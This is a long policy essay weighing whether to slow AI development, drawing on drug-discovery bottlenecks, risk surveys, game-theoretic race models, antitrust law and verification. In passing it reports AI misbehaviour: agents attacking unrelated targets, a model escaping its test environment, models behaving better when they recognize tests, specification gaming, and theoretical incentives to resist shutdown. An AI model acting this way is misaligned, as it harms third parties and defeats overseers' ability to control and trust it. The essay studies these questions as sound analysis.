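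Redesigning existing proteins went better. OpenAI's models redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to their target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound to it. But binding is an early step, and nobody yet knows whether these proteins are safe or do anything useful in a patient.

Software also has bottlenecks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not keep up either.

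The formula for drugs roughly fits these figures. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else would raise releases by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. People would have to speed up the rest of the work, such as testing and deciding what to build, to gain much more.

The effect on the whole economy is still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low because about three-quarters of the extra investment was spent on imports. Neither figure measures how much AI benefits the people who use it, since building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a use for it. Furman left out productivity gains,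 and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues also find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They attribute most of the recent rise in productivity to causes that predate generative AI, and note that most firms use AI very little or not at all. They expect large effects eventually. For now, the case for developing AI quickly depends much more on forecasts than on measured benefits.

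### Could less advanced AI be enough?

Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence think the world can have most of the benefits without it. They could mean that researchers should rely on narrow systems, or that everyone should make better use of the general models that already exist.

Narrow systems have an impressive record. Work on AlphaFold, which Amodei himself calls a narrow tool in a narrow domain, won a Nobel Prize. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a generally sober review of AI in drug discovery, cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found by training a network to predict which molecules kill bacteria. Narrow tools are also still improving. *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* (Zhang, 2026) describes RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins atom by atom and works about ten times as fast as the previous version. Its developers used it to make two enzymes that worked in the laboratory.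 One breaks down a toxic organophosphate, and the other cuts a protein fragment linked to a disease in which harmful deposits build up in the body's tissues.

The bottlenecks strengthen this case. If trials take most of the time, a more powerful discovery tool adds little to a good one. And if most firms hardly use AI, they have a lot to gain from models that already exist. Those models would also get cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year, which would cut the cost of a given task by 96% in three years. (The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would give this up.)

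The counterargument is that general models are catching up with specialist ones. The first row of the table gives laboratory results, and the other rows give results from computer tests.

| Test | General model | Specialized tool |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins that bound to their target | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designs built successfully around a fixed feature | 43.7% (OpenAI's internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
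| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The first comparison is loose. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the 19% comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, not from a side-by-side test of the two systems. Anthropic's models have made similar progress. Губайловский's *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками* reports that new versions of Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins more accurately than specialized networks did.

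The general models did best in computer tests, which are the weaker evidence. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes its own specialized protein model, OpenAI warned that such tests are often of limited value because nobody knows whether a better score means a more useful protein. OpenAI also still needed specialized tools to get its designs into the laboratory. At the end of 2026, general and specialized systems seem to work best together.

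General models have another advantage, which is the best reason to doubt that narrow AI is enough. A protein-design tool speeds up one step, while a system that can do a biologist's whole job might speed up many, including planning trials and preparing the evidence for regulators. In the formula, such a system would reduce T as well as D.

This evidence is a much weaker reason to build superintelligence. GPT-6.2 is a general model that already exists, and a government could halt development at today's level and keep every result in the table except the one from the internal model. That exception matters somewhat, because the more capable internal model made a real difference on a test where GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. But it falls far short of showing that patients need a system far more capable than the best humans.

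How much people would lose from a halt also depends on which benefits they want. Current models and narrow tools could probably produce many of the drugs that clinical trials will have room to test over the next decade. Nobody knows whether they could stop aging, which Bostrom's figure of 1,400-year lives depends on. Someone who mainly wants better cancer drugs can accept a long halt more easily than someone who hopes never to grow old.

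### What would settle the matter

An experiment could answer part of the question within months. Researchers would assign two similar teams the same diseases and laboratory budget. One team would use specialized tools and models already on the market, and the other would also have a company's best unreleased model. If the second team found many more working candidates, or solved problems on which the first made no progress, delaying the most advanced models would harm patients more than the bottleneck argument implies.

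Drug trials will give slower but better evidence. About a third of drugs normally pass phase 2, the first real test of whether they work. If AI raised that share to half, researchers would need results from roughly 60 drugs to tell the improvement from luck, and few drugs developed with AI have got that far. The results due by 2029 will also be for drugs developed with much weaker AI tools than today's.

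Records of when drug candidates enter and leave each stage of development would also help. Better models would bring cures sooner if companies start trials as soon as they have something worth testing, but would mostly lengthen the queue if promising drugs are already waiting for patients, money or factory space. Drug companies already know these dates for every candidate they have tested, and could publish them.

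## How large the dangers are, and whether time reduces them

How likely a catastrophe is and whether a delay would make it less likely are separate questions. One person can put the risk at 50% and think waiting would not reduce it, while another puts it at 2% and thinks a year of work would halve it. The smaller the risk, though, the larger the share of it that a year's work must remove to make the delay worthwhile.

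### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most cited numbers come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In one version of the question, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the researchers disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

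Small changes in wording made little difference. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's organizers, three of the four versions of the question had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had 10%. The answers depend much more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are presumably more worried than most.

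Researchers' answers may also depend on whether the question mentions extinction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked open-ended questions, and very few researchers brought up existential risk. The blog is anonymous and a weak source, but the result is believable. It is also consistent with the 5% median, since a person can think a disaster has a 5% chance and still name something else first.

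Forecasters also disagree. Kauk cites a tournament in which superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) gave risk estimates roughly ten times lower than those of domain experts. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Underestimating the speed of progress doesn't make superforecasters wrong about extinction, but it weakens the case for deferring to them because of their records.

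Some specialists are far more alarmed. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Mowshowitz (*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the chance of an eventual disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

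Opinion among researchers may be moving the same way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. People can favor that policy without thinking extinction is likely.

These estimates are weak not only because there are no past cases to draw on, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but also because people copy one another. In his main experiment, Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Human respondents have also read the earlier polls, which could influence their answers in the same way.

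Breaking the estimate into steps helps less than one might hope, because few people can tell a 60% chance from an 80% one on questions like these, and the difference compounds. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the total risk is 26%. If each has a 60% chance, the total risk is under 5%.

### A skeptic's argument

The best-known argument for a high risk does have six steps. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes this version from Carlsmith:

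1. Powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad attacks the support for steps 3 and 4, which comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful, but so is money, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI agents want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

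A misaligned system isn't necessarily such an agent. One that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have documented worse failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests, but Thorstad points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He expects a model that has learned from a vast range of human writing to understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

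Thorstad also examines a mathematical version by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In simplified form, an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is being switched off, and it could rank them in any order. That state comes first in only a third of the possible orders, so the other two-thirds give the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with a large group of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. With ten such states and the same two others, a harmless state comes first in 10 of every 12 orders. Engineers could then remove the danger by adding more harmless states, unless counting the possible orders is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Training also doesn't choose values at random. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have had values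 that favored robbing her, but it isn't just luck that they don't.

Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that anyone has shown catastrophe to be likely, but it is a much weaker reason to think the risk is tiny. He disputes the claim that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic power. A 5% risk requires much less than that, since one sufficiently capable system might be enough. His test of GPT-4o also shows only that the model can identify what is wrong, not that an agent built on such a model would refrain from doing it.

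### How speakers reach opposite conclusions

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which optimists and pessimists disagree. They collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, and a third merged the results. The models also filled in premises the speaker had left unstated, and sorted all the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

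The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments and marked the disagreements that did not depend on another. The table compares these root disagreements with what we would expect if people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
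|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defenses to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that AI systems will modify themselves and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential mistake. Research could in principle narrow both disagreements.

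The method is limited because one host chose the speakers and about three-quarters of all the conclusions in the collection depended on at least one premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, which had opposing experts talk for months, found the same pattern and very little convergence.

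Values probably matter more in the debate about pace than they did in the guests' discussions. Those were mostly about whether AI is dangerous, and values played a small role because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction. Two people who agree on a 5% risk could still disagree about a ten-year delay because only one of them counts future generations.

### The incidents of 2026

The clearest new evidence about step 4 is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Amodei reports that agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a separate OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

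Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Supporters of precaution can go further and argue that companies that cannot control today's agents should not build stronger ones. Accelerationists can answer that people noticed the problem, the harm was small, and developers now know what to fix. This is how More and Andreessen expect progress to work.

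The incidents support each reading to some extent, and how much they should change someone's estimate depends on what that person expected. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and thinks such incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should raise their estimate to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks the incidents were equally likely in both worlds should not change their estimate. The incidents make it harder to believe that models which understand human wishes will reliably follow them. But they provide much weaker evidence about step 5, because the agents seem to have been trying to succeed at tests rather than to gain power over people.

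### Why a year might help

Amodei argues for slowing down on the grounds that today's models, unlike those of 2023, misbehave in ways worth studying. Developers can observe the misbehavior, trace it to something in the training, change the training and see whether the misbehavior stops.

Some of the work doesn't need new models. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China might steal a dangerous model that a company had held back, and slowing down would no longer help. Better security mostly takes time and money, so it is one of the surest gains from a delay. A delay would also help public institutions. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have just started work, and legislators need months to write a law, however advanced AI is.

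It is less clear that a year would solve alignment itself. Christiano expects better ways of grading models' behavior to help for the next few generations, but thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Lifland expects the work to take many years. A single year would still help if each year of work removes some of the danger, but if a half-finished solution is useless, one year achieves nothing unless the rest follow.

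### Why it might not

Bostrom favors a pause once AGI exists, but he warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm than good. The mildest failure would be wasted time, because safety researchers would only have models without the most dangerous abilities to study. This objection is weaker now that existing models misbehave in ways their developers don't fully understand, but it would become stronger again if researchers ran out of things to learn from those models.

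A pause can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose companies triple the computing power of their largest training runs every year, and a government bans such runs for two years while factories keep making chips. The first run after the ban could use nine times as much computing power as the last one before it. If researchers also kept improving their methods at the rate Carlsmith cites, halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, those methods would be eight times as efficient. The combined effect would be like a 72-fold increase in computing power in one step, with no intermediate models in which people could see dangers coming. Governments could avoid this by restricting research as well as training, as Christiano's pause would, or by letting training runs grow gradually after the ban.

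The most serious worry about delay is that less careful developers gain ground. Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival with a 10% risk, and the rival has a 20% chance of building it first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. If the careful company waits a year, its own risk falls to 4%, but the rival's chance of being first may rise. The delay lowers the total risk only if that chance stays below one in three. At 30%, the total is 5.8%, and at 40% it is 6.4%.

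These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether a company should stop alone. They also show that the objection applies much less to a slowdown that binds the rival too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) partly answers the objection even for a single company, by proposing that the company move its staff to alignment and products during the pause and resume training if others don't follow.

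### How timelines change the answer

The best time to slow down AI development is shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted a discussion of this timing between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagree mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months without much more computing power or data.

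Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that without a substantial slowdown misaligned AI will probably be in charge a couple of years from now.

Suppose a one-year pause now would cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point if the explosion is coming within three years, and by nothing otherwise, because researchers would be studying the wrong models. At a 50% chance of an explosion within three years, the expected cut is 0.25 points. At 15%, the middle of Erdil's range, it is 0.075 points. The break-even figure given earlier was 0.125, so Kokotajlo should favor a pause and Erdil should not. But if the pause would cut the risk by a full point when an explosion is coming within three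 years, the expected cuts are 0.5 and 0.15 points, and both should favor it because both figures are above break-even.

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument for waiting is that if companies paused now, "people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that seemed pointless could make the public less willing to accept another one later. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable on Erdil's timeline, but on Kokotajlo's the evidence might come too late to act on. Both think even the lower probability is high enough that the world needs a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty.

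They also disagree about how future AIs will treat people, and whether it matters that current ones are mostly nice. A slower transition would give people longer to find out whether AIs stay nice as they become more powerful.

The forecasting record doesn't clearly favor either of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with the AI Futures Project's own scenario and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. At 75%, the progress the scenario expected in twelve months takes sixteen. That error is small for such an aggressive forecast. The comparison doesn't test the predicted intelligence explosion, which is still in the future.

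### Measuring whether safety work keeps pace

Much of this dispute is about facts that companies could measure. The most obvious is how often agents do something seriously wrong that nobody asked for. Outside evaluators should count the total number of these incidents as well as the rate per task, because agents are doing more tasks. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but companies give it four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. Evaluators should also record how much damage each incident did and how much it could have done.

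Low incident counts would be only partly reassuring. As with side effects in drug trials, ruling out rare failures takes many trials, about three million for a one-in-a-million failure, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Evaluators also need to know whether they would catch a model that was hiding something. One way to check is for a team to secretly train a harmful goal into a model and let other researchers look for it. If, with the same effort, the researchers find the goal as often in each new generation of models as in the last, detection is keeping up. If they find it less often, capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, even if known incidents are falling.

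It would also help if companies wrote down, before training a model, which dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviours they expect, and evaluators scored the predictions afterwards. Frequent surprises would mean that developers don't understand their methods well enough to take large steps.

None of these tests directly measures how much a delay improves safety, but the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 provide a rough experiment. If the two companies' detection rates and forecasts improve much faster during these months than before, the delay is improving safety. If they barely improve, either the companies are using the time badly or researchers need something other than time. Evaluators could partly tell these explanations apart by checking how many staff and how much computing power the companies moved to safety research.

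## Whether development can be slowed, and started again

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still oppose slowing down because they expect somebody less careful to keep going. A company or country that holds back loses its place to a rival. If so, each has a strong reason not to go first, even if the world as a whole would be better off with slower progress.

### The race as a game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this as a game between two countries. Each chooses either to race toward superintelligence or to pause and put safety first. Winning safely is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, losing is worth 0. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which costs both countries an amount C. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give each one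 these results:

| C | Rival pauses, country pauses | Rival pauses, country races | Rival races, country pauses | Rival races, country races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When losing control is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1), each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma people usually have in mind.

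When C is 5, each country should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. When C is 10, a country should pause even if its rival races, because racing too would raise the chance of disaster from about 12% to 15%. The best strategy changes when C is about 1.6 and again when it is about 8.9.

An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader should then pause regardless of what the other country does, but the other country should race, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

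*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, gives a simpler rule. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A commenter pointed out that leaders who expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

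Winning may also be worth less than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* lowers its payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because a country gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its own systems. The 15% risk could rise as countries race harder. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race leads governments to move resources from control research to capabilities.

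The game depends on what governments believe, though, and they may not be very afraid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, argue that fear is growing. But their examples of government action date mostly from 2023 and 2024 and include an American executive order on AI safety that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

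### Companies and antitrust law

Companies face the same kind of race, with more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

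An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI earns the winner 10 if it is safe, but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 100. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A firm that loses to a rival earns nothing but still faces the same risk of disaster, so losing is worth 0.2 × −100 = −20. Each firm therefore tries to win, even though all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

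The firms could solve this problem by agreeing to slow down, but American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a weak defense; in 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026)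 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share safety research, but an agreement to delay new models restricts competition much more directly. A company can legally slow down on its own, but it is less clear how courts would treat the conditional pause that Irving defends, in which a company resumes training if others don't follow. The condition protects the company's position, but a plaintiff could call the announcement an invitation to collude. Antitrust law is a weak argument against a compulsory slowdown, because a law that imposed the same limits on every company would not require the companies to agree on anything.

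A company that stops alone may also waste its lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to pause together shortly before superintelligence and use their whole lead for alignment work. A company with a six-month lead that stopped too early would use up those months before they could help its researchers most. Irving replies that Alexander mainly argues against an unconditional pause, but concedes that a conditional one is not necessarily easier to get, since a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

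### Checking that a rival has stopped

No court can enforce an agreement between China and the United States, so each would need to see what the other was doing. Frontier training needs large data centers full of specialized chips that very few companies can make. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the two countries would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and companies would train models only in audited data centers.

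Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal tools for discreet verification are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often replace them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, thinks that governments could make verifying AI treaties about as manageable as nuclear verification was. They would first have to develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and build a partial inspection system that they could later expand quickly.

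Research on better methods is much harder to detect than a data center. At the rate of progress Carlsmith cites, a secret project with only 1% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about four and a half years. Inspectors could rule out such projects only with surveillance so intrusive that it would itself be dangerous. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits on computing power as methods improve.

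Even good inspections may become inadequate during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six.

In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheat who is discovered in time gets 1.0, because the other country resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of timely discovery satisfies

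3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5

which is true when p is at least about 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so it will spend up to 1.5 on monitoring.

Adequate monitoring costs 0.86 at the start of the pause. But factories keep making chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors therefore have to find it sooner, which raises the cost of adequate monitoring to 1.8 by the end of the second year. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap between them has not changed.

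| Change to the example | How long the agreement lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The follower has to match the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 months |

The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is believable, and it is a problem for a five-year pause like Plan A's. A possible remedy is to limit the production of new chips as well as their use. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, because at a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

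Acting alone also has mixed results in Gan's model. With both countries racing, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29%, close to the 27% from a pause by both, but a longer pause by the leader alone would let the follower overtake. Some gentler measures backfire. One cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the total danger to 97%, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and lets the reckless follower catch up. These results assume that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79%, instead of 7%.

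The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to protect its lead. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months, so preventing theft and leaks may matter as much as withholding chips. Export controls can also make verification harder, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry and because smuggled chips won't appear in anyone's declaration. However, the United States might be able to offer relief from the controls in return for inspections.

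### What China says

China's leaders have not promised to slow AI development. Their 2023 rules for generative AI commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally, and recent policy does the same. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These measures would regulate AI but not necessarily delay it.

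The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

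The Qiushi essay is hard to reconcile with the common American assumption that China would race whatever the danger, though it is not official policy, and Chinese officials could use such language mainly to justify tighter control at home. If Chinese leaders believe what it says, they may be playing the stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma. Washington, which called Amodei's pacing plan a hoax, may be at least as hard to persuade as Beijing.

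Chinese critics have reasons to distrust American proposals. Fudan University's commentary pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests, and Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request to accept second place. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts 18.9 months if the leader would win half of the control in a race, but only 10.8 months if the leader would win 55%, because the follower then gains less by cooperating.

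### Precedents for restraint

Scientists have paused promising research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers generally complied.

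In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed the early fears were exaggerated. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

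Asilomar is encouraging because the pause ended without proof that the research was perfectly safe. But the pause depended on a small community of scientists, most of whom relied on public money and had little commercial reason to hurry. They could also match containment to the danger. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI has already had a model escape from its test environment.

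Restraint on human cloning has lasted. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Countries give up little by holding back, since few people want a cloned child and cloning offers no military advantage. A related taboo on editing the genes of embryos that will become children was easier to break. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

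Weapons are a closer comparison because rivals want them badly. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge program for years. Limits on nuclear tests worked better. An informal moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, but a 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from far away. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to verify.

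Rivals have kept their promises mostly where they had little reason to cheat or could easily see each other cheating. Advanced AI gives them strong reasons to cheat, so the most promising basis for an agreement is chips and data centers, which they can see.

### The fear that a pause would never end

Some accelerationists fear that a pause would slow AI development more than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. The essay attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. Progress would then depend only on slow improvements in chips.

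Investors might well leave during a pause, but they would have good reasons to return. Companies now know that customers will pay for AI, which they did not know before the earlier AI winters, and whoever sold the first better model after a pause could earn a great deal. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares the fear that development would never restart to that of a burning person who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it.

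The essay's list of forces also leaves out better methods. Suppose spending on the largest training runs fell by 90%. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the smaller budget would take about eight years to buy as much computing as the old one did. If better methods also halved the computing power needed for the same results every 16 months, half as fast as the rate Carlsmith cites, the smaller budget could achieve those results in about three years. A collapse in investment could therefore cause a painful delay, but the delay is unlikely to be permanent.

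Commercial demand cannot end a legal ban so easily. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance of restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Governments could pass such a ban deliberately, keep extending a temporary one, or set standards that nobody can meet. Germany shut down its older reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident, then decided to abandon nuclear power altogether. People who feared for their jobs might defend an AI pause long after the original danger had passed.

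Barnett also argues that a ban lasting decades would probably require a global police state, because training advanced AI would keep getting cheaper. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) fears that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide moratorium could become a permanent tyranny. This risk is a good reason to oppose an indefinite ban. The need for such a government also makes a permanent halt less likely, since a ban would eventually fail without one. The most plausible bad outcome is a halt of a decade or two, which would still be terrible for people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from AI.

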